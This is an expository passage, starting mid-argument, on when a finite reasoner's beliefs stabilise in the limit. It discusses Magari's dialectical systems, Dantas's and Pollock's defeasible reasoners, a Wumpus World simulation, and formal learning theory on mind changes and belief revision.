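But this can happen only finitely often. We can write 1 for a sentence that the reasoner keeps or that is waiting for its next chance, and 0 for one that it has discarded. The first three sentences start as 111. Each discard turns a 1 into a 0 and can turn zeros back into ones only to the right of that digit. For example, 110 can become 101 or 011, but never 111 again. The binary number formed by the digits therefore falls with every discard. Three binary digits have eight possible values, so the reasoner can make at most seven discards among the first three sentences. Among the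 first n it can make at most 2ⁿ − 1, so it settles every sentence.

The resulting theory is consistent, because any contradiction would follow from finitely many sentences and the reasoner would eventually find it. The theory is also complete, meaning that it contains either S or "not S" for every sentence S. If the reasoner permanently discards S, "not S" follows from the fixed axioms and the earlier sentences it keeps, so it keeps "not S".

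The reasoner's final beliefs depend on the order of the list. Let C be the arithmetic sentence stating that no proof from Peano's axioms ends in a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Peano Arithmetic can't prove C if it is consistent. Peano Arithmetic also can't refute C if its axioms are true. If the list starts with C, the reasoner keeps C forever, and if it starts with "not C", the reasoner keeps that instead. In the second case, the reasoner has a stable but false belief that its own axioms are contradictory, and it never corrects this belief because it never finds a contradiction.

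No list that an algorithm can produce would lead the reasoner to exactly the truths of arithmetic. Arithmetic can express "program P halts on every input", and the argument about Q shows that no finite reasoner has the right stable beliefs about all such sentences. This reasoner ends up with a false belief about Q rather than no belief, because its final theory is complete and so must contain either "Q halts on every input" or its negation.

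A reasoner can do better if it looks for a description of any world in which a given sentence is true, rather than for the truth about the whole numbers. For any sentence of first-order logic (without function signs or names) that could be true, there is such a world, made of numbers, whose basic facts are limit-computable. *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models* traces this result to a 1939 proof by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. Georg Kreisel and Andrzej Mostowski independently showed in 1953 that the basic facts cannot always be decidable.

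### Revising an axiom instead of discarding it

Mathematicians often repair a refuted claim rather than abandon it. Andrews and San Mauro give the example of "all prime numbers are odd". The number 2 is a counterexample, so the claim becomes "all prime numbers greater than 2 are odd". Two later versions of Magari's systems include this kind of repair. A q-dialectical system discards an axiom that leads to a contradiction, but when an axiom meets a counterexample, the system puts a new version in the same place. A p-dialectical system replaces the axiom in both cases.

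A system that can replace its axioms may again fail to settle. Suppose an axiom states that there are at most 10 prime numbers, and each repair raises the number by one. There are infinitely many primes, so the system will refute every version in turn. Each refutation also removes every axiom further down the list, so those places can't settle either. A system is loopless if each place in the list holds only finitely many axioms over the whole run. Magari's original systems can't loop in this way because they don't replace axioms. Andrews and San Mauro note that no algorithm can decide whether a given q-dialectical system is loopless.

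Amidei and colleagues show that when a p-dialectical system loops, its final theses are the consequences of the axioms in the places before the first place that never settles. A reasoner that endlessly repairs its first axiom therefore has no stable beliefs.

In loopless systems of all three types, the final theses form a limit-computable set. Each such set is also equally hard to decide as some enumerable set, meaning that a method for deciding either one would yield a method for deciding the other. Conversely, for each enumerable set, each type of system has a set of final theses that is equally hard to decide.

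The types differ in how many mind changes they allow. For a plain dialectical system, an algorithm can work out in advance a limit on how often each sentence will change its status, as with the bound of 2ⁿ − 1 discards. For q-dialectical systems, in general no algorithm can do this. Their final theses can also depend on the speed of deduction, unlike those of plain dialectical and p-dialectical systems. Given two q-dialectical systems with the same list, logic and repairs, one may discard an axiom because it finds the contradiction first, while the other replaces it because it finds the counterexample first.

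Amidei and colleagues showed that p-dialectical systems can reach every set that plain ones can, and some that plain ones can't. They also showed that q-dialectical systems can reach every set that p-dialectical ones can, but left open whether they can reach more. Andrews and San Mauro proved in 2025 that they can, by constructing a q-dialectical system whose final theses differ from those of every p-dialectical one. For each p-dialectical system, the construction uses the q-dialectical system's choice between discarding and replacing to put two axioms, a and b, in opposite orders in the two systems. Suppose b comes first in the q-dialectical system and a comes first in the p-dialectical one. The construction then makes a and b contradict each other, so the q-dialectical system discards a. If the p-dialectical system gives up a as well, the construction makes b contradictory by itself. The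 q-dialectical system then discards b and takes a back, because a conflicted only with b. In the p-dialectical system, a came before b and was given up for another reason, so it can return only if that system also gives up something that the q-dialectical system keeps.

The ranking changes when deductions must follow classical logic. The final theses of a consistent, loopless system then always form a complete theory, like the completion of arithmetic above. Amidei and colleagues prove that q-dialectical systems can reach only the complete theories that plain dialectical systems can. This is because the sentence that signals a counterexample now has a negation, which the complete theory must contain. Once the system has permanently accepted that negation, every new counterexample produces a contradiction, so the system discards axioms instead of replacing them. A p-dialectical system continues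 to replace them. One such system settles on a completion of Peano Arithmetic for which no algorithm can compute in advance how often each sentence may change. But its final theory is still limit-computable, so it too contains falsehoods about arithmetic.

### Rules that look for an absence

In Magari's original procedure, whether a sentence on the list is kept depends only on the finitely many sentences before it. Defeasible rules can depend on one another in less orderly ways. The simplest bad case is the rule "believe p as long as p is not believed". A reasoner with only this rule and an empty initial store, KB0, finds p missing and adds it. It then finds p in KB1, so the rule no longer supports p and the reasoner deletes it. This repeats forever, with p in the store at every odd stage and missing at every even one.

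The rule is at fault here, because the reasoner has no hard question to answer. It has no stable beliefs. A reasoner that did nothing would have none either, yet it would settle everything. Pollock's theory avoids the problem by counting any argument that defeats itself as defeated. *John Pollock's System* (Koons, 2025) sets out the theory, on which an argument is undefeated if everything it immediately rests on is undefeated and everything that would defeat it is defeated. A self-defeating argument can't consistently be undefeated, so a reasoner that follows Pollock settles on not believing p.

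Dantas's nonmonotonic reasoner adds a conclusion ψ at once and deletes it if the exception φ turns up. A deeper problem with this reasoner is that φ may itself be a tentative conclusion, which enters the store, leaves it and enters again. Dantas overlooks this case when he concludes that ψ is a stable belief exactly when it follows in the logic. He considers only the case where φ enters the store at some stage and the reasoner deletes ψ, and the case where φ never enters and ψ stays.

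The following rules, which are not Dantas's, show the damage this can do. They apply to every program P and every input k. P is "faulty" if it runs forever on some input.

- Believe "P runs for ever on k" unless "P halts on k" can be inferred.
- From "P runs for ever on k", infer "P is faulty".
- Believe "P halts on every input" unless "P is faulty" can be inferred.

The reasoner can also run programs, and it infers "P halts on k" when the run of P on input k ends. These rules are not circular, and they support "P halts on every input" exactly when it is true. Suppose P does halt on every input. The reasoner first believes that it does. It then considers input 1, assumes that P runs forever on it, infers that P is faulty and withdraws its belief. When the run on input 1 ends, the reasoner withdraws the assumption and everything that rested on it, and restores the belief. The same thing happens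 with input 2 and every input after that, so the belief never becomes stable even though the rules support it. Working on several inputs at once could be worse, because some run might always be unfinished, and "P is faulty" would then always have some support.

The argument about Q applies to every finite reasoner, so a better timetable will not help. Requiring the four properties that Dantas wants a nonmonotonic logic to have will not help either. Let D be the set of conclusions that the three rules support. Suppose that a store's consequences are whatever follows classically from the store together with D, if the two are consistent, and from the store alone otherwise. This logic has all four properties. Adding a store's consequences to the store changes neither whether it is consistent with D nor what follows from it. The logic is also nonmonotonic, because adding "P is faulty" to an empty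 store can remove the conclusion that P halts on every input. An empty store's consequences about programs are exactly the correct ones, so no finite reasoner that starts with an empty store can have them as its stable beliefs. Dantas's claim therefore fails for some logics that meet his conditions.

The same rules are a problem for Pollock. In the graph of all possible arguments, "P halts on every input" is undefeated exactly when P does halt on every input. A reasoner that was interested in every sentence of this form and met Pollock's two conditions would have correct stable beliefs about which programs halt on every input, which is impossible. So whether a reasoner can be i.d.e.-adequate depends on the rules it must follow as well as how well it reasons.

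Dantas's method does work for the sentences An and Bn, because a proof is never lost once it has been found. The method can also handle tentative exceptions, provided that each conclusion depends on only finitely many tentative conclusions and none depends on itself. The reasoner first settles the conclusions that depend on no others, then those that depend only on these, and so on. "P halts on every input" breaks the first condition because it depends on a separate tentative conclusion for every input.

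## What does stability in the limit tell a reasoner that has to stop?

Every actual reasoner stops at some point, because it has to act or runs out of time. It then has one store of beliefs from the endless series, and in general it has no way to find out which of those beliefs are stable.

### No signal for the last change of mind

Suppose a reasoner adopts each Bn at stage n and permanently deletes it if it finds a proof of An. Suppose also that an algorithm could signal, for each n, when the reasoner's opinion about Bn is final. The signal might come very late, but it would always come, and never before the opinion was final.

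Anyone could then find out whether An is provable by running the reasoner until light n comes on and checking the store. If Bn is there, it will stay there, so An has no proof. If Bn is missing, the reasoner has deleted it, so An has a proof. This procedure would decide provability in first-order logic, so by Church's theorem the lights are impossible.

The argument applies to any reasoner that settles every sentence. If an algorithm could signal the reasoner's last change of mind about each sentence, one could decide which beliefs are stable by waiting for the signal and then checking the store. So if the set of stable beliefs is limit-computable but not decidable, there is no such signal. In that case, any computable formula for a deadline by which the reasoner settles each Bn must fail for some sentences. Otherwise, reaching the deadline would serve as the signal.

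No algorithm can give a signal that is always right and eventually comes for every sentence, but partial signals are possible. The deletion of Bn is one, and the reasoner might also recognise some unprovable sentences by their counterexamples. Adding the belief "my belief in Bn is final" does not help. The reasoner could adopt and drop this belief along with Bn, but it would be no better supported than Bn.

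A reasoner can lack the signal even when it can easily check that the belief is true. For example, a reasoner might believe "n = n" for every number n, but drop that belief for one stage if it ever finds a proof of An. All these beliefs are stable and obviously true. But given a signal that the reasoner would never again drop "7 = 7", one could find out whether A7 is provable by checking whether the reasoner had already dropped it.

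Purely deductive reasoning is an exception, because whatever the classical reasoner has proved stays in its store, provided it makes no mistakes and never has to give up a premise. But a sentence that is not yet in the store may still enter it later.

### Acting on the reasoning done so far

Pollock designed his program OSCAR for reasoners without this guarantee. No algorithm can decide in general whether there is an argument for a given conclusion, so none can decide whether there is an argument that would defeat it. Pollock (2007) points out in *OSCAR* that a reasoner therefore can't rule out all possible defeaters before it accepts a conclusion. OSCAR builds arguments first, then works out which of them are defeated by the others it has built, and does this again when it finds a new argument. Pollock calls such reasoning "doubly defeasible", because new information or a new argument from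 old information can defeat a conclusion.

He therefore needs to distinguish conclusions justified by the arguments built so far from conclusions warranted by all possible arguments. A reasoner that has to act relies on what is justified at that moment. *The Theoretical Basis* compares this to the presumption of innocence. It is reasonable to act on an undefeated conclusion even though nobody can prove it will never have to be withdrawn. In her first ten seconds, for example, the traveller was justified in believing the 9:15 would run, although the belief was never warranted.

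Pollock treats plans in the same way. There are infinitely many possible plans, so a reasoner can't wait to find the best one. It should adopt a good plan and be ready to replace it. Pollock says that "nothing is ever completely finished", since the reasoner may need to reopen even a problem it has solved.

The presumption of innocence allows a reasoner to act on a conclusion but does not measure the risk of doing so. The reasoner may be justified in holding both a conclusion it drew a second ago and one that has survived a year of searching for objections. Pollock's requirement that a reasoner eventually settle each question correctly does not distinguish them either, because it places no condition on any particular stage of the reasoning.

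Pollock made this point himself in 1995, with an example that Dantas quotes in his dissertation. One reasoner reasons well from the start, while another draws conclusions at random for its first million steps, then withdraws them all and carries on like the first. The two have the same stable beliefs, but it would be foolish to act on anything the second believes during those million steps. The example works with any finite number of steps, because changing finitely many stores at the beginning never affects which beliefs are stable. A reasoner may therefore still be perfect in the limit, however badly it has behaved so far.

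Pollock therefore also wants reasoners to be interruptible, meaning that it should be reasonable to act on their beliefs whenever they have to stop. Dantas accepts this requirement but admits that he can't state it precisely. Pollock seems to mean that reasoners should make the relevant inferences early. But which inferences are relevant depends on the problem. Dantas connects the difficulty of choosing them with the frame problem, a puzzle in artificial intelligence about what a decision-maker can safely ignore.

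The reasoner that believes Bn until it proves An deletes only false beliefs. Once it has adopted B1 to B100, the number of false beliefs among them never rises, so for those hundred sentences stopping later is never worse than stopping earlier. The reasoner still can't tell how many errors remain. For a reasoner that withdraws and restores conclusions, stopping later can be worse. For example, someone may be right that all swans are white, give up the belief on Herbert's word, and then have to answer a question about swans before remembering what Simon said about Herbert.

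### Is an efficient reasoner more rational?

If a reasoner can't reach the limit, how far it gets may still matter. In *No rationality through brute-force*, Dantas argues that efficiency is therefore part of rationality. He thinks a reasoner is more rational if it uses its resources better, not if it has more time or memory. He says that his own memory has worsened without making him less rational, and that a pill that made him think faster would not make him more rational.

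His argument has three premises:

1. With more and more resources, a reasoner whose costs grow polynomially would get infinitely farther along its reasoning sequence than if they grew exponentially.
2. If so, polynomial reasoning enables a finite reasoner, under certain conditions, to get closer to maximum rationality.
3. If both of these hold, the computational complexity of a reasoner's methods matters to epistemology.

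A cost is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. The first premise rests on a theorem that exponential cost divided by polynomial cost tends to infinity:

exp(i) / poly(i) → ∞ as i → ∞

A reasoner with a budget of u steps can reach stage i if getting there costs no more than u. Dantas derives a second theorem about the farthest stage each reasoner can reach:

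max{i : poly(i) ≤ u} / max{i : exp(i) ≤ u} → ∞ as u → ∞

The table applies this to two budgets and adds a reasoner with the steeper polynomial cost n¹⁰.

| Budget | Farthest stage at cost n² | Farthest stage at cost 2ⁿ | Farthest stage at cost n¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a million steps | 1,000 | 19 | 3 |
| a trillion steps | 1,000,000 | 39 | 15 |

With a million times as many steps, the n² reasoner gets a thousand times as far, while the 2ⁿ reasoner gets only 20 stages farther. The n² reasoner was about 50 times as far along as the 2ⁿ one, and is now more than 25,000 times as far. The n¹⁰ reasoner eventually overtakes the 2ⁿ one too, but only after the budget passes 5 × 10¹⁷ steps, which would take 16 years at a billion steps a second.

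Dantas accepts that some exponential methods are better than some polynomial ones for all practical purposes. He compares a method whose resource use grows as 1.00001ⁱ with one whose use grows as i¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The polynomial method is better only when the resource budget is a number with more than 100,000 digits. He replies that he is studying the upper bound of rationality, which finite reasoners approach only in the limit, and that the polynomial method is always better in the limit.

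That reply makes the second premise crucial, and it is the weakest of the three. Stage 1,000 and stage 19 both have infinitely many stages after them, so neither is nearer to the end. Dantas concedes that "closer to the limit" makes no sense when the difference between stages is finite. He thinks it makes sense here because the difference tends to infinity. But the difference is finite for any given budget, so his concession covers every actual comparison. If the budget were unlimited, both reasoners would go through all their stages, and if their sequences were the same, they would have the same stable beliefs.

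Dantas's dissertation contains a better way to define closeness. It scores a set of beliefs by the function g = (t − f) / (t + f + c), where t is the number of true beliefs, f the number of false ones and c a positive constant. No finite set of beliefs can score 1, but a reasoner's score gets nearer to 1 as it adds true beliefs. Suppose each stage adds one true belief and no false ones, and c is 1. After a million steps, the n² reasoner's score is about 0.001 below 1 and the 2ⁿ reasoner's is about 0.05 below. After a trillion steps, the gaps are about 0.000001 and 0.025.

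By this measure, one finite stage can be closer to the maximum than another. The n² reasoner's shortfall is 50 times smaller than the other's at the first budget and 25,000 times smaller at the second, as Dantas needs. But the difference between their scores falls from about 0.049 to 0.025 and keeps shrinking towards zero. So whether efficiency matters more or less as resources grow depends on whether we divide the shortfalls or subtract the scores, and Dantas gives no reason to prefer division.

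Comparing stage numbers is also risky, because an inference in his model can contain any finite number of steps. Renumbering the n² reasoner's stages so that stage k ends after 2ᵏ steps would make it count as exponential, even though it would take the same steps in the same order. After a million steps, it would have completed 19 stages instead of 1,000.

The comparison is fair if both reasoners have to pass through the same stores or do the same tasks. Dantas says his reasoners are otherwise identical, and he suggests a suitable task in a note. The task is to check the consistency of sentences built from parts of the form "A or B", where A and B are atomic propositions or their negations. With 138 atomic propositions, even Cherniak's ideal computer could not finish the truth table. Krom's algorithm, from 1967, instead combines pairs such as "A or B" and "not B or C" into "A or C". The set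 is inconsistent exactly when, for some p, this produces both "p or p" and "not p or not p". Only 38,226 sentences of this form are possible, so a computer would soon finish.

Here the efficient reasoner is clearly better off because it answers more questions correctly in the time it has, which has nothing to do with the limit. This weaker argument for efficiency seems right, but it favours whichever method is faster for the reasoner's actual problems and budget, and that may be an exponential-time method.

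The third premise relies on the principle that a feature matters to epistemology if it brings a reasoner closer to maximum rationality under conditions that matter to epistemology. Dantas thinks the conditions here matter because more reasoning usually puts a reasoner in a better position. That is plausible for sensible reasoners, but not for one partway through a million random steps.

He concludes that a rational reasoner should use polynomial methods "if possible". He connects this with a remark in Michael Sipser's textbook on computation that exponential methods typically search through every candidate solution, and that a deeper understanding of the problem sometimes reveals a polynomial method. This is the reason for the slogan against brute force. The qualification "if possible" matters in many cases. For arbitrary sentences built with "and", "or", "not" and "if", nobody has found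 a polynomial test of consistency, and whether one exists is the open question of whether P equals NP. For beliefs like Bn, efficiency can't provide a deadline. A reasoner may reach stage n in n² steps, but no computable function, polynomial or exponential, gives a stage by which it will have settled each Bn.

### Two reasoners in a cave

Since Dantas can't define interruptibility in general, he proposes to study it by simulating reasoners that have to act. His dissertation does this with Wumpus World, a game from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. A player explores a cave divided into squares, starting in one corner. Every other square has a 20% chance of containing a deadly pit. The cave also contains a heap of gold and a beast called the Wumpus, which kills anyone who enters its square. The player feels a breeze in squares next to a pit and smells a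 stench in squares next to the Wumpus. These signs are not completely reliable, because Dantas gave every square except the first a 1% chance of a breeze even with no pit nearby, and the same chance of a stench even with no Wumpus nearby.

A player earns 1,000 points for getting the gold, 1,000 for surviving and up to 1,000 for accurate beliefs, measured by g. Each action costs one point. Dantas wrote two players with the same perception and memory but different ways of reasoning:

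- The Bayesian player assigns each square a probability of containing a pit. It updates these probabilities by going through every combination of pits in the unvisited squares that border the area it has explored.
- The defeasible player follows Pollock's theory. It believes that a square has a pit, believes that it doesn't, or has no belief either way. A breeze is a reason to believe that there are pits in all the neighbouring squares, except those it has ruled out.

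Suppose a player has felt breezes in both of the squares next to its starting corner. Three unvisited squares border these two, and one of the three borders both. The Bayesian player gives that square an 85% chance of having a pit and the other two 31% each. The defeasible player believes that all three have pits.

Dantas ran 1,000 trials for each cave size, from 2 × 2 to 10 × 10 squares. As the caves grew, both players' average scores levelled off at around 2,000 out of 3,000. He takes this to mean that they found the gold in about two-thirds of trials and had five true beliefs for every false one, though other combinations would give the same total. About 21% of caves are impossible to solve, for example because pits surround the gold. Both players' memory use grew polynomially with cave size. The defeasible player's number of steps also grew polynomially, while the Bayesian player's grew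 exponentially.

Dantas's Bayesian player avoids the large memory demands for which Bayesian reasoning is often criticized. Pollock calculates that a complete set of probabilities for 300 simple propositions would contain about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the estimated number of particles in the universe. The player instead stores which squares affect which, together with a few basic probabilities. It still has to work through the combinations of pits, but it needs to store only one at a time. Nine bordering squares have 512 combinations, and each further square doubles the number unless the squares fall into independent groups.

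This doubling is the better evidence that the growth is exponential. The nine cave sizes could not show it by themselves, since a polynomial can fit any nine points. Dantas also cites Cooper's 1990 proof that calculating probabilities in networks of this general type is NP-hard, which makes a polynomial-time method for all of them very unlikely. But the proof doesn't rule out a faster method for these particular caves.

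The equal scores may be partly due to how the players choose their moves. The Bayesian player values entering a square at 1,000 times the chance of gold minus 2,000 times the chance of death, and it leaves the cave if no move is worth more than zero. In the example with two breezes, if the cave is 3 × 3, the gold is in one of six unvisited squares. Entering one of the two less dangerous squares is then worth about 167 − 625, or −458, even if the Wumpus is elsewhere. The Bayesian player leaves, and so does the defeasible player, so the more precise probabilities make no difference here.

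Dantas himself doesn't think the result carries over to uncertain reasoning in general, because two features of the game favour the defeasible player. First, the players only have to reason from effects to causes, such as from breezes to pits. A defeasible reasoner that also had to reason from causes to effects could reason in a circle, with a small piece of evidence seeming stronger each time. Pollock's last theory can handle such circles, but it takes exponential time.

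Second, the defeasible player can ignore most of the ways one possibility affects another. If a breeze could come from either of two pits, finding one of them makes the other less likely. The defeasible player ignores this when it reasons about pits, without lowering its score. In other problems, a reasoner that ignored such connections might count the same evidence twice. Dantas concludes that defeasible reasoning is the better model only for problems with both features.

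The simulation also never makes the players act before they finish reasoning. They have incomplete evidence, but each completes its calculations before it moves. The score penalizes actions but not steps of reasoning, so the Bayesian player's slowness doesn't lower its score. Capping the number of reasoning steps before each move would test the effect of having to stop early, and the cap would probably lower the Bayesian player's score more in the larger caves.

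### Working out what someone else will believe

People often need to predict the conclusions of other finite reasoners. One method is to imagine being in their position and see what one would conclude. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) call this simulative reasoning, and note that most earlier work in artificial intelligence did not state precisely when the method gives all and only the right answers.

The method can fail even if the observer knows the other person's beliefs and rules. In *Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources*, Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2009) present a logic for limited reasoners that reason about one another's beliefs, and show that such reasoners can attribute the wrong beliefs to each other. In a simple example that is not from the paper, Ann's memory has room for four sentences, and she never deletes any. She believes that it is raining, that if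 it rains the dam will break, and that if it rains the match will be cancelled, which leaves room for one conclusion. Ben knows all this and guesses that she will infer that the match will be cancelled. If she infers that the dam will break instead, her memory is full, so she can never add the conclusion Ben attributes to her, and he stays wrong about her permanently.

Alechina and colleagues propose adding reasoning strategies to the logic. If Ben knew that Ann always used the first rule on her list, he could follow the same steps to the right answer. His version of her reasoning might run behind hers, but for any sentence she settles, he would eventually be right about her and stay right. He wouldn't get a signal that this had happened. If Ann were the reasoner that believes Bn until it proves An, Ben could know her strategy perfectly and still have no general method for working out which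 of these beliefs she will keep.

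## When do beliefs settle while new evidence keeps arriving?

Dantas keeps the evidence fixed and asks which beliefs survive further reasoning. Formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Putnam and Gold in the 1960s, instead studies whether a learner's opinion will settle on the truth as the evidence grows without end. It usually assumes that the learner sees at once what the evidence so far rules out.

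The theory starts with a set of possible worlds and a question that has one right answer in each of them. The learner receives data one item at a time. A method is any rule that gives an answer, or no answer, after each finite run of data. It solves the question in the limit if, for every possible world and every stream of data that world could produce, it eventually gives the right answer and keeps giving it. It may change its answer any finite number of times before then. Dantas's stable beliefs, by contrast, can be false and concern only the reasoner's actual evidence.

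### A solvable question and an unsolvable one

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), an ornithologist examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all of them are black. A bold method answers "yes" after the first black raven and switches to "no" if she finds a raven of another colour. This method is right from the start if she only ever sees black ravens, and otherwise from the first exception onwards, so it solves the problem with at most one change of mind. A cautious method that asserts only what the observations prove does not solve it, because it never answers if all ravens are black.

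The ornithologist can't tell whether the bold method's answer will change again. As William James put it, "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. A reasoner that believes Bn until it proves An can't tell whether its belief is final either, because it may still find a proof of An. For the ornithologist, the next raven could be white even if she had drawn every possible conclusion from the ravens she has seen.

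Suppose now that she will see infinitely many swans, each black or white, and asks whether only finitely many of them will be black. No finite number of swans can prove or refute either answer. She can still settle on the right one if she knows that one of the colours will eventually stop turning up. She can go by the latest swan, answering "finitely many" if it is white and "infinitely many" if it is black. If she instead kept her first answer until the evidence refuted it, she would never correct a wrong one.

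Without that background knowledge, both colours might keep turning up for ever, and no method solves the question. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, prove this with a "demon" that chooses the data. Applied to swans, the demon has two rules:

- If the method's latest answer is "infinitely many", show it a white swan.
- If it has given any other answer or none, show it a black swan.

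If the method settles on "infinitely many", every swan from then on is white, so only finitely many are black and the method is wrong. If it never settles on "infinitely many", black swans appear infinitely often, so "infinitely many" is the right answer and the method has failed to settle on it. The demon doesn't have to exist for this argument to work, as long as the stream of swans it would choose is possible.

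The ornithologist can still go by the latest swan and achieve something weaker. She will settle on "finitely many" if it is true and keep abandoning it if it is false. Kelly and Schulte call this verification in the limit. It is the empirical counterpart of having the right stable beliefs, and her changes of mind resemble those of the reasoner that keeps dropping and restoring "P runs for ever on some input". Kelly and Schulte note that Gold's and Putnam's classification applies in both settings. In the limit, a computable learner can verify exactly the Σ⁰₂ hypotheses and decide exactly the Δ⁰₂ ones.

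### What makes a question solvable

A hypothesis is verifiable if some finite amount of data will prove it whenever it is true, and refutable if some finite amount of data will disprove it whenever it is false. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable, and "all ravens are black" is refutable. Kevin Kelly's theorem, as the encyclopedia reports it, is that a question is solvable exactly when each answer amounts to a list of refutable hypotheses joined by "or". The list can be infinite if its items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. "Only finitely many swans are black" meets this condition because it means that at most one swan is black, or at most two, and so on. "Infinitely many swans are black" meets it only if the reasoner knows that one colour will run out, since it then means that at most one swan is white, or at most two, and so on.

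This version suits a learner that records everything in order. Other learners may be able to verify a claim but not refute it. For example, a photograph can prove that foxes visit a garden, but no photograph can prove that they don't. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) gives a condition that covers both cases, and *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) states an equivalent one. The answers must be countable, meaning they can be numbered. Each answer must also divide into countably many pieces of the form "V and R", where V is verifiable and R is refutable. "Exactly two swans are black" is such a piece, because it combines "at least two are", which is verifiable, with "at most two are", which is refutable.

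A simple method shows why the condition is sufficient. The learner can choose the pieces so that no two overlap, number them, and believe the first one whose V the data have verified and whose R they have not refuted. Suppose piece 5 is the true one. Pieces 1 to 4 are false, so each has either a false V, which the data will never verify, or a false R, which they will eventually refute. The data will verify the V of piece 5 and never refute its R, so the learner settles on piece 5.

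The condition is also necessary. Baltag and colleagues show that if a method solves a question, then for each world there is a finite run of data after which no further data true in that world would move the method off the right answer. Otherwise, more true data could always move it off that answer, and joining these additions together would give a stream on which the method never settles. There are countably many finite runs of data, and each picks out one piece of the required form.

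### Three ways to revise a ranking

Belief revision theory describes a learner by how plausible it finds each possible world. The learner believes whatever is true in all the worlds it finds most plausible, so each policy for changing the ranking is also a way of learning. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, compare three policies for a learner that receives the information p:

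- Conditioning deletes every world in which p is false.
- Lexicographic revision moves all the worlds in which p is true above all the others.
- Minimal revision moves only the most plausible of the worlds in which p is true to the top.

Lexicographic and minimal revision otherwise leave the order unchanged. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets showed that conditioning and lexicographic revision can each learn whatever is learnable if the starting ranking suits the problem. Minimal revision can't, as an example with three worlds shows. Suppose that either only foxes, only badgers, or both visit a garden, and that a camera will eventually photograph every kind of animal that visits. The learner starts with the ranking "foxes, badgers, both", and the table gives its ranking after each photograph, with the most plausible world first.

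| Photograph | Conditioning | Lexicographic | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox | foxes, both | foxes, both, badgers | foxes, badgers, both |
| badger | both | both, badgers, foxes | badgers, foxes, both |
| fox | both | both, foxes, badgers | foxes, badgers, both |

Minimal revision switches between "only foxes" and "only badgers" forever. After the second photograph, its top-ranked world is one that the first photograph had already excluded, because the policy changes the ranking too little to preserve earlier evidence. A different starting ranking would not help. "Both" has to start below the other two, because if only foxes visit, every photograph will fit "both" just as well as "only foxes". But "both" can never rise from the bottom.

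Baccini and colleagues also show that minimal revision can learn any problem in which finitely many observations single out each world, if it starts by ranking all the worlds equally. It can also learn any problem with finitely many worlds if the learner can observe absences as well as presences. Minimal revision would therefore work in the badger example with a camera that could establish that no badgers visit.

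This is consistent with the encyclopedia's statement that any solvable question has a reliable method that makes only "minimal" changes, because "minimal" there means satisfying the AGM postulates, which conditioning does. Those postulates restrict how the learner's beliefs change, while minimal revision is also designed to preserve the ranking behind them.

Conditioning has costs too, because the learner may need opinions about more than the question it has been asked. Suppose one farmer puts rings on her geese but not her ducks, and her neighbour rings his ducks but not his geese. A learner has to work out whose bird it is watching. It will see whether the bird is a duck or a goose, and will eventually see a ring if there is one. If it simply ranks one farmer above the other, it goes wrong on one of the unringed birds. It succeeds if it ranks unringed birds above ringed ones, though nobody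 asked it about rings. (The birds are an illustration of a four-world problem that Baltag and colleagues credit to Konstantin Genin.)

Learning by conditioning can require a learner to start with beliefs that can't all be true. Suppose a jar contains some finite number of coins and the learner only ever observes upper limits, such as "at most 12". It should always guess the largest number still allowed, since the true number will eventually appear as a limit and no lower limit will. To do this by conditioning, it must find each number less plausible than the next. So before it has any data, it believes of every number that the jar contains more coins than that. Any finite set of these beliefs is consistent, but together they rule out every finite number. Baltag and colleagues compare this to the lottery paradox and leave open whether it is acceptable.

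### Keeping a hypothesis until the data refute it

A learner that ranks possible worlds by plausibility, without ties, and conditions on new data will believe in the top-ranked world until the data exclude it. Learning theorists call a method conservative if it never abandons a hypothesis that still fits the data. Being conservative does not limit an ideal learner's ability to identify the actual world, because such a learner can learn whatever is learnable by this kind of conditioning. However, requiring a computable learner to be conservative can reduce what it can learn, a result that goes back to Dana Angluin's 1980 work on learning languages from examples.

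The following problem, which is not hers, shows why. For each n there is a machine that prints whole numbers, in any order and perhaps with repetitions. The learner knows n and has to work out which numbers the machine will print. If An has no proof, the machine eventually prints every whole number. If An has a proof, the machine either does the same or prints only the numbers from 0 to s, over and over, where s is the stage at which a fixed search first finds a proof of An.

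A computable learner can solve this by believing "every number" while it searches for a proof of An. If it finds a proof at stage s and has seen no number above s, it switches to "0 to s". If a larger number then appears, it switches back. It changes its mind at most twice, but it is not conservative, because it drops "every number" while that belief still fits the data.

Suppose a computable learner solved the problem for every n and was also conservative. Given 0, 1, 2 and so on, it would eventually answer "every number", since a machine might print all the numbers in that order. Suppose it does so after the number m. If the search first found a proof of An at some stage s ≥ m, the numbers so far would also fit a machine that prints only 0 to s. Nothing that machine printed could contradict "every number", so the learner would never change its answer and would be wrong forever. Therefore,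 if An has a proof, the search finds it before stage m. Running the learner to find m and then checking those stages would decide whether An is provable, which Church's theorem shows is impossible.

A learner that already knew which An are provable could be conservative, starting with "0 to s" wherever possible and moving to "every number" only if a larger number appeared. A finite learner has to guess before it knows the possibilities, so it must be free to change its mind because of its own reasoning.

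### Counting changes of mind

A method that succeeds in the limit can still give bad answers for any finite period at the start, and so can a reasoner whose beliefs eventually stabilize. Learning theorists such as Kelly partly address this by also asking how many times a method might have to change its answer.

Suppose the ornithologist has seen only black ravens but answers that some raven is not black. She must eventually switch to "all ravens are black" in case that is true. If she then sees a white raven, she has to switch back, so she changes her mind twice, while the bold method needs at most one change. To minimize mind changes in the worst case, she must answer "all ravens are black" or not answer yet.

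The encyclopedia gives a procedure for finding the smallest number of mind changes that is always enough. The procedure gives rank 0 to every hypothesis that finite data could prove, rank 1 to every hypothesis that finite data could prove if those of rank 0 were known to be false, and so on. If every hypothesis eventually gets a rank, the highest rank is the number sought. In the raven problem, "some raven is not black" has rank 0 and "all ravens are black" has rank 1. In the swan problem, no finite data could prove either answer, so the procedure can't assign any ranks. That question is still solvable if one colour must eventually stop appearing, but no fixed number of mind changes is always enough.

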